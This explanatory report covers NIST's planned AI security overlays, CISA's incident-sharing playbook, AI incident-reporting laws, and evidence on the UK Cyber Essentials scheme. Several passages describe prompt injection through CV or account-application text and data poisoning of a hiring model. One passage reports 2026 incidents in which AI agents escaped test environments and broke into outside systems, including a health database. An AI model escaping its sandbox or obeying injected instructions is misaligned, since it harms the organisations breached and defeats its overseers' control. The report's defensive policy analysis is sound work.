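| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline from January 2026, with 11 sample controls |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model | No draft published |
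| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | No draft published |
| NISTIR 8605D | AI agents, with one use case for a single agent and another for several agents | No draft published |

Predictive AI, such as a bank's fraud detector, makes forecasts or sorts things into categories. NIST (2026) developed the outline for predictive AI around two business processes. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and orders maintenance. In the other, a model reads job applicants' CVs, predicts who would succeed and does the first round of screening.

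NIST chooses the controls by going through its classification of attacks and matching each relevant attack to controls in the catalogue. It then works out which of these an organisation should already have, and adapts the controls to the use case. It can change a control's requirement, fill in a blank that the catalogue leaves to the organisation, or add to the explanatory discussion.

NIST left the requirements unchanged in all 11 sample controls. It filled in one blank, specifying that organisations should look for vulnerabilities when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its training software, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Everything else it added is discussion. This fits NIST's view that AI needs mostly familiar controls, and it lets auditors keep using their existing procedures. But six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate-impact baseline,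 so an organisation that had implemented only that baseline would have new work to do.

Some of the advice will not carry over to the later volumes. For one control, the advice is to check incoming data for system commands, much as programmers detect SQL injection. That can work for a model that receives sensor readings, but it would give the owner of a language model false confidence, because prompt injections are ordinary sentences.

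The overlays would add AI measures to the moderate baseline, and the outline is written for organisations that already have the whole baseline and a working security programme in place. A large bank or a federal agency may meet this condition, but many small firms, such as the furniture shop with a chatbot, would not. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

### Least privilege, from the catalogue to an AI system

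Least privilege (AC-6 in the catalogue) is one of the 11 samples. In its general form, the control requires an organisation to give users, and software processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. For example, an accountant may open the payroll but not the engineers' source code, and a backup program may copy files but not edit them.

For predictive AI, the discussion extends to "users, services, models, and pipelines". A pipeline here is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains the model. The discussion advises organisations to consider giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it, and to restrict each to particular datasets, model files and computers. It also says that the necessary permissions are expected to change during the system's life.

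The CV-screening system illustrates the difference. Its owner could follow the advice with three accounts.

| Account | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring service | The current model and new CVs | New applicants' scores |
| Training pipeline | Past CVs and the results of interviews and hires | The next version of the model |
| Monitoring service | Scores and logs | Only its own alerts |

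Suppose an applicant uploads a CV containing malware and takes over the scoring service. If all three programs share one account, the attacker can also replace the model file or rewrite the hiring records used to train the next model (data poisoning). With separate accounts, the attacker can falsify scores, read new applicants' CVs and copy the current model, but cannot change the model or reach the training data. Separate accounts also make the attack easier to investigate, because the logs show which program made each change.

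Separate accounts do not protect the model against input submitted through legitimate channels. An applicant can still reword a CV until it scores well, and if the company hires that person, the training pipeline will later use the CV as an example of success. The owner needs other controls for this, such as checking new training data and comparing each new model with the previous one.

#### What a version for agents would have to add

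NIST has published no wording for agents, although its discussion for predictive AI already includes them among the "non-human identities" that need limited access. Copying the rest of that discussion would not be enough, because an agent's tasks are harder to predict. The scoring service does the same job all day, so its owner can list the permissions it needs in advance. An email assistant may have to search a calendar one hour and send a contract the next. Permissions for everything it might do would include reading outside messages, searching private files and sending mail, which together make data theft possible.

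An overlay for agents would therefore need to limit permissions for each task and take account of whose text the agent is reading. For the second requirement, it could use the rule David C of the NCSC recommends, under which the agent's permissions drop to those of the text's author, or CSA's taint tracing. NIST could add either to the control as an extra requirement, which would go further than anything in the samples for predictive AI.

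### Participation and speed

NIST has missed its targets for the overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay for predictive AI early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project's page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

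Consultation takes up part of this time. Nine authors have 1,400 comments to deal with, an average of more than 150 each. Reporting on meetings is slow too. Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published their *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* on 3 August, 16 months after the event. NIST's reference to resources suggests that staff and money also matter, but it hasn't said how much each cause contributes. The AI work is not unusually slow for NIST, whose profile for semiconductor manufacturers took 22 months to get from its first public draft to its second.

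Delay does less harm to the profile than to the overlays. An outcome in the profile, such as managing the identities of AI systems, will probably still be sensible in 2028. The overlays' advice on controls for a particular kind of system goes out of date sooner, and NIST has put agents in the last volume, although workshop participants singled them out as the subject that needed more attention. Meanwhile, CSA has finished its addendum on agents, and agencies in five countries, including the United States, have issued joint advice. Organisations that deployed agents in 2026 have had to rely on such documents.

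The risks of predictive AI are better understood, so starting there lets NIST settle its method on an easier case before applying it to agents. But NIST could still have published a short, provisional list of controls for agents, just as it published the outline for predictive AI. A dozen controls, marked as going to change, would be more useful to a company deploying an agent now than a complete set in 2027.

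### How voluntary texts gain force

NIST cannot penalise a company for ignoring its guidelines, but legislators, officials and customers can make them binding. Federal law and a mandatory standard, FIPS 200, already require agencies to choose controls from SP 800-53 for most of their information systems. A 2017 executive order also required agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework.

Procurement extends these duties to suppliers. A company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a government programme whose security baselines come from SP 800-53. Defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet the requirements of SP 800-171, which NIST derived from SP 800-53. Large contractors often impose similar terms on their own suppliers, so a small manufacturer may have to follow a NIST text without dealing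 with the government.

Some states reward compliance instead of requiring it. An Ohio law of 2018 gives companies a legal defence when customers sue them after a data breach, if their security programme reasonably conforms to the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or another recognised framework. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a comparable defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI. These defences give companies a financial reason to adopt voluntary guidance and to keep records showing that they did.

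None of these rules automatically makes the Cyber AI Profile or the overlays binding. Organisations that must use SP 800-53 do not have to use every overlay, and NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. To make an overlay binding, an agency or a large customer would have to name it in its own rules or contracts. Companies seem aware that this can happen. When NIST revised the semiconductor profile in response to comments, one of the significant changes was to clarify that the document is voluntary and non-regulatory.

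Because the guidance could later become legally binding, its exact wording matters, and companies with federal contracts have a strong reason to join the drafting early, when they can change a word by submitting a comment. In the present outline, organisations "consider assigning" separate identities to the parts of an AI system. If a buyer copied that phrase into a contract, the supplier would only have to consider assigning them.

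## Sharing AI incident information between firms and governments

NIST's drafting team works from published documents and meetings, so it learns little about attacks that victims keep quiet. Guidelines stay current only if the companies involved disclose such attacks. In January 2025 CISA published a procedure for sharing this information, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. CISA developed it with companies and with American and foreign agencies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry. The voluntary playbook is for firms that supply, develop or adopt AI.

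### How CISA and the companies built the playbook

CISA worked out the procedure in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident and decide at each stage what they would do and whom they would tell. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024. The AI data company Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco that September, with a scenario about an attack on AI in financial services. About 150 people took part, from US agencies, foreign governments and companies including IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI.

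An exercise can reveal problems that a written consultation would miss. For example, a company's lawyer may approve a draft that tells firms to share information promptly, then refuse to release a particular log when the scenario calls for it. But firms in an exercise don't face angry customers or a falling share price, so the exercises could not show whether they would report a real incident.

### What a firm reports and what happens next

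The playbook covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents. Its checklist of useful information includes how the firm noticed the problem, which AI systems it affected, what the attacker did and how the firm has responded. The firm also uses a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely CISA may share the information. "Red" restricts it to the people who receive it directly, and "clear" allows anyone to publish it.

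CISA can then compare the report with others, warn organisations that may be affected, share ways of detecting the attack, and publish an advisory. CISA says only that it may take these steps, so a firm that reports is not guaranteed to receive anything in return.

Suppose an American bank finds the same hidden instruction in ten applications for accounts. It sends CISA the text, the dates and a description of what its AI agent did, marked for sharing with other banks but not the public. CISA could warn the other banks within hours, and they could search their own files for the text. Someone revising a guideline would also need to know why the agent was able to act on the instruction. The bank may have given it too many permissions or skipped a test. Firms have the most reason to leave out this explanation, and CISA can warn other banks without it.

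### A legal protection with an expiry date

Firms that share information about threats rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's internet address or method. A firm that meets the Act's conditions is protected from lawsuits over sharing this information, and it does not break antitrust law by sharing it with a competitor. Regulators generally may not use the information to punish the firm, and agencies do not have to release it under freedom of information law. Before sharing, the firm must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) explains that the Act also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

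The protection covers only the sharing of information about an incident. If a bank's AI agent leaks a customer's data, the customer can still sue over the leak.

Congress has also left the protection at risk of expiring. The Act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026), and a stopgap now keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups are pressing for an extension. The groups, which represent banks and utilities among others, want it to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The extension is stalled in the Senate because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists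 that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

A company can hardly build a reporting procedure around a legal protection that may soon expire, because its lawyers have to assume that reports sent after it expires will not be protected.

### The test of 2026

The exercises were about attacks on AI systems, but in 2026 AI companies' own agents carried out intrusions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their AI had also entered other organisations' systems. On 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June.

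The Express Tribune reports that companies often made these disclosures weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered the incident. Some disclosures may have been late because the company's own monitoring had missed the incident, rather than because the company kept it secret.

#### What companies offered

Companies have been more willing to cooperate against outside threats. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems (OODA Loop, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). On 27 August OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies published an open letter, "A call for collective action on cyber defense" (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*). An open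 letter shows what its signatories will publicly support, but it is not enforceable.

This kind of cooperation has good precedents. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, recalls that Microsoft detected destructive software in Ukrainian networks hours before Russia's invasion in 2022, alerted the government in Kyiv and sent out new protections. However, Microsoft was reporting someone else's attack, whereas an AI company whose own agent had broken into a hospital would be reporting its own failure.

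In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on their own conduct. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called it "morally binding".

#### What Singapore and other governments requested

At Singapore's annual cyber security conference in October, ministers from several countries asked the large AI companies for full and immediate transparency about incidents. At one meeting, companies including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met UN officials and representatives of seven foreign governments, among them Australia, China and the United States. Chee (2026), in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, quotes Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, as saying,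 "We need to know something when it happens... in real time".

Shanmugam argued that the companies have the technology and learn of an incident first, and that every country depends on them. Baldoni makes the related point that a company hosting an agent may be able to watch, restrict or stop it, which a government usually cannot do. A week earlier, another Singaporean minister had told parliament that government agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents. That is only mildly reassuring, because Australia's experience shows how long such an intrusion can stay out of public view.

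The companies did not commit to a deadline. Shanmugam described them as cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress". Singapore's written guidance for system owners could not have imposed a deadline, since it does not bind the companies that develop the models. Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, told parliament that organisations could not just wait for others to warn them and had to take their own precautions.

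#### The White House task force

Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. CISA already does much of this work, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found the agency "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Four weeks later, it was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) warned that, without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

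The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first meeting nevertheless discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. In November, he said there had been progress on national standards for such reports.

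A second reporting channel could confuse firms. The 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits generally depends on firms sending information to the government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. If Michael's system runs elsewhere, companies will want to know whether the same protection applies before they use it. They also need to know whether a report to one body counts as a report to the other. CISA remains active, and on 3 December *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) described new defensive guidance from the agency. Leaving CISA out of the task force therefore separates the officials designing the reporting system from some of those who write defensive guidance.

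### Why firms hold back

Liability is the concern that industry groups press hardest. A detailed incident report describes what a company did wrong, and a customer's lawyer could use it against the company. At its November meeting, the task force discussed ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The October warning to AI developers was harsher and included threats against companies that take inadequate corrective action or fail to take responsibility. It is reasonable to treat the victim of an intrusion more gently than the company whose agent caused it, but a developer that expects punishment will have its lawyers edit the report, and guideline writers will learn less from it.

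A company that reports its failures can also look less safe than a competitor that says nothing, even if the competitor has had more of them. Confidential reporting is the usual answer, but it protects a company's reputation only while the incident stays secret. A researcher or a prime minister may announce an incident that the company planned to keep quiet. OpenAI ended up apologising for the Australian breach and answering questions at an inquiry there.

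AI companies are also competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to do. The 2015 Act lets them exchange information about threats, but it is much less clear that the Act would protect an agreement to delay a product until every company had fixed the same weakness. Such an agreement might be the most useful response to a serious report.

Customer confidentiality is a harder problem for AI than for older kinds of software. The evidence of an ordinary attack is often an internet address or the hash of a malicious file, and neither reveals anything about the victim's business. The evidence of a prompt injection is text, perhaps in the middle of a patient's medical letter or a client's contract. The 2015 Act's rule on removing unrelated personal information still works if the hidden instruction can be understood without the surrounding text. If the attack depends on that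 text, a company may have to either disclose confidential information or leave out details that make the report useful.

### Voluntary reports and legal deadlines

Two American states have passed laws that make reporting the most serious incidents mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit.

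| Arrangement | Who should report | What they report | Time limit | Largest fine for a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | Firms that supply, develop or adopt AI | Incidents and vulnerabilities | None | None |
| Singapore's request | Large AI companies | AI incidents | "Real time", not binding | None |
| California's law | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | $1 million, for large developers |
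| New York's law, from 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million |

The voluntary arrangements cover far more incidents than the laws do, but companies have a stronger reason to report the few that the laws cover. California's definition is particularly narrow. It covers a developer's loss of control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and it separately covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that entered a health database and injured nobody would probably fall outside the definition, so the 15-day deadline might not have applied to an incident like Australia's even if it had happened in California.

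The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply, and a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue. The legal duty to report probably matters more than the size of the fine, because employees who want to report an incident can cite the statute, and a manager who wants to wait has to justify breaking it.

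Supporters of voluntary sharing also have a serious argument. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, quoted in The IT Nerd, calls the American system a "bet" on voluntary sharing, in which companies learn from attacks on others before they become targets themselves. Companies can share a suspicion long before they know whether it meets a legal definition. A law with heavy penalties could discourage such early sharing, or lead cautious firms to flood an agency with trivial reports.

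Experience in 2026 suggests that voluntary sharing works acceptably for attacks by outsiders but poorly for failures that embarrass the company reporting them. For those failures, a compulsory report of a few basic facts within 72 hours, followed by a protected and more candid discussion of causes, would work better. The state laws set the deadline but define incidents too narrowly, and the federal protection for candid discussion may soon expire.

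### From an incident to a changed guideline

No published guideline cites a report that a firm made under CISA's playbook as the reason for a change. The closest case is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, including one on notifying the government. They came a few months after the summer's disclosures. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which companies test models, the kind of environment from which OpenAI's agents had escaped.

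The incidents very probably prompted the practices, but this is weak evidence that confidential sharing helped. The companies had already disclosed the incidents publicly, and the agencies name no company or event in their introduction. A reader cannot tell which practice would have stopped which intrusion, or whether the agencies learned anything privately that was not already in the news.

Confidentiality makes it hard to show that an incident report led to a new control, because an agency that promises to protect a firm's identity cannot easily explain whose mistake prompted the change. The agency could still publish a count, for example that six firms had reported agents with unnecessary permissions and that a revised provision addresses this. From 2027, California's emergency services office will have to publish a similar yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without identifying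 the companies.

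## Cyber Essentials, a voluntary baseline with a long record

No AI security guideline is old enough for anyone to know whether the organisations that follow it suffer fewer successful attacks. Cyber Essentials, a voluntary UK scheme, has a much longer record. It has certified organisations in basic security for ordinary computers, accounts and networks since June 2014, so officials can count how many hold a certificate.

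### Origin, controls and certificates

In *Cyber Essentials*, NCSC's brochure about the scheme, deputy director Chris Ensor recalls that industry challenged GCHQ, NCSC's parent intelligence agency, to identify the controls that really mattered. GCHQ had been investigating attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used well-known techniques, and one or more of just five controls would have stopped them.

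Officials then took the list to industry bodies, including IASME (a consortium that works on security for small firms), the Information Security Forum and the British Standards Institution. Industry suggested many more controls. Officials asked whether each would make a tangible difference against an attacker who works over the internet with publicly known tools, and whether it was worth the extra cost to applicants. They kept the original five. Industry had more influence on the certificate, because officials worked with firms to develop a way of checking the controls at a fixed price.

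| Control | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Allow access from the internet only to necessary and secure services |
| Secure configuration | Set up devices to reduce vulnerabilities and run only what they need |
| User access control | Give accounts only to authorised people, with only the access they need |
| Malware protection | Stop known malware and untrusted software from running |
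| Security update management | Install the available fixes for known vulnerabilities |

NCSC and IASME revise the detailed requirements every year, but IASME's *Important Update* (2026) confirms that the five controls stayed the same in April 2026.

Cyber Essentials has two levels of certificate. For the basic one, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor from a licensed company reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* puts the price of the basic level at £320 to £600 and the price of Plus at about £2,000 or more.

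Only 1.1% of applicants for the basic certificate fail, according to NCSC's brochure. Many firms probably fix their problems before they apply, which is what the scheme is for. But a questionnaire is a weak check against wrong answers, and the failure rate alone doesn't show how often firms give them.

The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, but since October 2014 the government has required certificates from suppliers on some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. In *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks all its industry partners to reach the lowest level of its own certification by 31 December 2026, a level that includes Cyber Essentials for business-critical systems.

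### What the controls can stop

The government's technical evidence comes from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study at Lancaster University. The researchers randomly sampled 200 vulnerabilities from a public catalogue for 2013 and 2014, all of which could be exploited over the internet with freely available tools. They also interviewed four small firms (a finance company, a group of scientific specialists, a web developer and a hotel business) and used the interviews to model the firms' networks. They then judged on paper, without launching any attacks, whether the five controls would protect each network against each vulnerability.

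The study is known for its finding that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the vulnerabilities in these firms. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later journal version by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, gives a more informative breakdown. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one of the four firms. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate two (1.5%). The headline figure therefore combines full and partial protection. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would remain exposed until the software's maker released a fix.

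The researchers also found that without the controls, the firms had no protection against any of the vulnerabilities. The study compares firms that have all five controls with firms that have none, but few real firms have none. Most of the 17 small firms in the accompanying survey already had a firewall, and a little over half managed their software updates. A certificate would therefore change much less at a typical firm than the study's comparison suggests. Updates matter most, since they helped against 87.5% of the vulnerabilities.

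The researchers left out insiders, targeted attacks and phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee, usually by email. Phishing is the most common attack that British businesses report. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 38% of businesses had experienced it in the past year, and about half of those with any breach or attack had experienced only phishing. The study also assumes that firms apply the controls almost perfectly. But *Mind the security gap* points out that attackers have compromised well-known organisations that held a certificate at the time.

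The 2015 study is good evidence that these controls are sensible against the attacks they were chosen for. Measuring how much certification reduces actual incidents requires observing certified organisations.

### What certified organisations report

DSIT commissioned such a study from the research company Pye Tait Consulting. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) draws mainly on two surveys from late 2023, one of 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and one of 516 that never had. The evaluators also interviewed 33 of the certified or formerly certified organisations.

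Of the certified organisations surveyed, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 85% believed that the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. But organisations that had never held a certificate rated their understanding and confidence about as highly. The evaluators suspect that this second group was overconfident. This is plausible, because some certified firms said the process had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. If so, confidence is a poor measure of security for both groups.

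The evaluators also asked how fully organisations would have implemented each control if they had never become certified. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, and the most common answer for every control was 10. Taken literally, these answers mean that certification changed very little. The evaluators suggest that these organisations may have been more careful than others from the start, or that they may overestimate what they would have done unprompted. Such overestimation would also cast doubt on their other answers, including their praise for the scheme.

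Some interviews do describe changes. One large business had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life and said nobody would have kept an eye on them without the scheme. The lighting manufacturer Marl International found that it already met about 90% of the requirements when it first applied. The outside test for the Plus certificate later uncovered more faults, which the company fixed. Certification seems to help such firms by making them find and close their remaining gaps. An attacker needs only one gap, so these improvements could matter more than the survey averages suggest.

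The evaluation did not measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Among surveyed organisations that use the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, only 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

The sample has weaknesses too. Certification companies passed the survey link to their customers, and nobody knows how many received it. In the telephone survey of uncertified organisations, only 6% of those contacted took part. The evaluators gave the two groups a similar mix of sizes and locations but could not match them more closely.

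### The insurer's 92%

Officials most often cite a different figure, that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security, and gave this figure as the evidence.

*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by Anne W of the NCSC, explains that the figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with a certificate. The insurance covers losses of up to £25,000 and is available to UK-based organisations that have certified all of their operations and have a turnover under £20 million.

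Insurance claims have an advantage over survey answers because a firm that claims has to report a specific loss. But neither Clark nor Anne W gives the number of claims or the period they cover, and both describe the comparison group only as organisations without a certificate. DSIT's evaluation gives slightly more detail on an earlier version of the figure. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Their claim rate was therefore 20% of the other group's in the earlier figure and 8% in the later one, although the five controls had not changed. A difference this large could easily result from a small number of claims or a change in the comparison group.

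#### Who is in each group

The main difficulty is the selection effect, since certified firms say they would have implemented most of the controls anyway. In an invented example, the certificate has no effect, and 20 of every 100 firms are careful. Careful firms make 0.08 claims a year per 100 firms, and the rest make 1.17. If five of the careful firms get a certificate, the remaining 15 careful firms and 80 others average almost exactly 1 claim per 100. Certified firms then appear 92% less likely to claim.

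The insurance itself could also produce a difference. Certified organisations get their policy free, while a firm that pays for cyber insurance may do so because it expects trouble. Some certified organisations told the evaluators that they already had a larger policy. After a serious attack, such a firm might claim on that policy instead, and the loss would be missing from the free policy's figures. A firm might also forget that it has free cover. Size could matter if the comparison group includes firms above the £20 million limit, since larger firms report more attacks.

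The 92% could also understate the benefit, because certified firms might make more claims than equally secure firms without a certificate. Certified firms may be better at noticing attacks. In an earlier survey by the research company Britain Thinks, which the evaluators cite, 50% of certified organisations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. Government suppliers may also be more attractive targets.

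The gap still seems too large to be due entirely to the scheme. Such and colleagues found that even when implemented almost perfectly, the controls fully protected against only about 70% of the vulnerabilities they were designed for, and insured losses can also begin with phishing. This comparison is rough, because attackers use some vulnerabilities far more than others. Most likely, the controls prevent some claims and selection accounts for a substantial part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how large a part without the insurer's data.

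### St. James's Place

The wealth manager St. James's Place sells its services through more than 2,800 independent partner businesses. In 2023 it began requiring them to have Cyber Essentials Plus certification. Its director of cyber security, Matthew Smith, later reported that security incidents among them had fallen by about 80%, which he attributed to the controls.

This evidence is much less prone to selection bias than the insurer's figure. The company required all its partners to get the certificate, including those that would never otherwise have applied, and it compared the network with that same network's earlier record. The partners also had to get the Plus certificate, so an outsider tested their systems.

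The comparison lacks a control group, however. The share of British businesses reporting a breach or attack also fell in the same period, from 50% in DSIT's 2023/24 survey to 43% in its 2024/25 survey. That is a relative fall of 14%, so the general trend could explain only a small part of the company's result. More seriously, companies tend to impose such rules after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one whatever they do. The network may also have taken other measures, and Smith credits "best practices" along with the controls. He has not published the number of incidents or a definition of one.

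St. James's Place provides the best available evidence that certificates reduce incidents, but this evidence is one company's summary of its own success. Yearly counts from 2020 onwards and figures from a similar network without such a rule would make it much more convincing.

### What a better study would need

The insurer could start at little expense with data it already has. It could compare certified and uncertified firms of the same size and industry, with the same policy and a similar claims history, and publish the number of claims in each group. A better study would follow firms before and after certification and check whether their claims fell more than those of similar uncertified firms over the same years. This would account for differences between firms that stay constant. But if a firm sought certification just as it hired its first security specialist, the effect of the specialist's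 work would still look like the effect of the certificate.

Random selection would solve this problem. The government could offer free certification to a random half of a group of eligible small firms, so that careful firms would be equally common in both halves. It could then compare all the firms that received the offer, including those that ignored it, with the firms that did not.

Such a trial would have to be large because claims are rare. If 1% of firms make a claim each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If certification cut claims by 92%, they would need only about 1,000. Both figures assume that every firm offered certification gets it and no other firm does. If only half of the firms offered certification got it, the first figure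 would rise to roughly 22,000.

The government has already paid to certify small organisations in vulnerable sectors, such as charities and legal practices. That programme had reached 554 organisations by 2025, too few for a useful trial even if officials had chosen them at random. An offer that the government announced in November 2026 could reach more. It lets more than 230 companies that have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge refer groups of small suppliers for free certification. If applicants outnumber places, a lottery would choose fairly among them and create a control group.

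Whatever the design, researchers should check for incidents in the same way in both groups. If they rely on what firms notice, a certificate that improves detection could appear to cause attacks.

### How much difference 5% can make

Even an excellent scheme does little for a country if few organisations join it. In DSIT's 2025/26 survey, 5% of businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate. As an illustration, suppose that uncertified firms make 1 insurance claim per 100 firms each year and certified firms make 0.08, which is 92% fewer. The average across all firms is then

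0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.954

claims per 100 firms. Without any certificates it would be 1, so the scheme lowers the total by 4.6%, and that is if certification causes the entire difference. In general, the proportional reduction is the share of firms certified multiplied by the effect on each. The next table applies this rule to other shares, and also to the case in which certification causes only half of the 92% difference.

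| Share of firms certified | Fewer claims if the whole difference is causal | Fewer claims if half of it is |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (all businesses) | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 12% (small businesses) | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| 35% (large businesses) | 32.2% | 16.1% |

When 5% of firms are certified, doubling that number would do more good than any improvement to the controls, because even perfect controls would raise the reduction only from 4.6% to 5%.

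The calculation leaves out effects on other firms. A certified supplier may protect its customers, while an attacker who fails at one firm may move on to the next. It also excludes firms that use the controls without a certificate. In DSIT's survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, almost five times the share with a certificate. Some may have learned from the scheme, since 13% of the never-certified organisations in the 2024 evaluation had used its published guidance. Many others would have had a firewall and antivirus software anyway.

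The 5% is probably a little high. DSIT equates 43% of businesses with about 612,000, so its survey represents roughly 1.4 million businesses, and 5% of these would be about 71,000. According to *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026), the scheme issued 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June 2026, some of them to charities and public bodies. This suggests a share of about 3%. Some respondents may have confused having the controls with having the certificate. Critics often use a total of more than 5 million businesses, which presumably includes people who work alone, and by that count fewer than 1% are certified.

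### What moved uptake

The share of businesses with a certificate rose from 3% to 5% between DSIT's last two surveys. Among small businesses it rose from 5% to 12%, and among large ones from 21% to 35%. The scheme's records show slower growth. The scheme issued 61,430 certificates of both kinds in the year to June 2026, 20% more than the year before, and nearly three quarters of the basic ones were renewals. According to the same records, 31% of large businesses already had a certificate in 2023. Rounding and chance therefore probably explain part of the rise between the surveys.

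Contracts are the best-documented reason for joining. In the 2024 evaluation, 35% of certified organisations said they first applied mainly to win government contracts, the most common answer. They reported that a third of their contracts in the past year had required a certificate. These answers are hard to reconcile with a government statement, reported by Muncaster, that none of the past year's applicants had applied because a customer asked. Large firms bid for more contracts that require a certificate and usually have staff who can handle the application, which may explain much of their lead.

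Private buyers can have a similar effect. If all 2,800 partners of St. James's Place renewed their certificates, they would account for nearly a fifth of the 15,185 Plus certificates issued in the latest year. Six large banks and building societies agreed in 2024 to explore wider use of the scheme among their suppliers. Businesses also told DSIT's interviewers that recent high-profile attacks had made their managers take the risk more seriously. News of those attacks may have helped too, but no study has separated its effect from the other causes.

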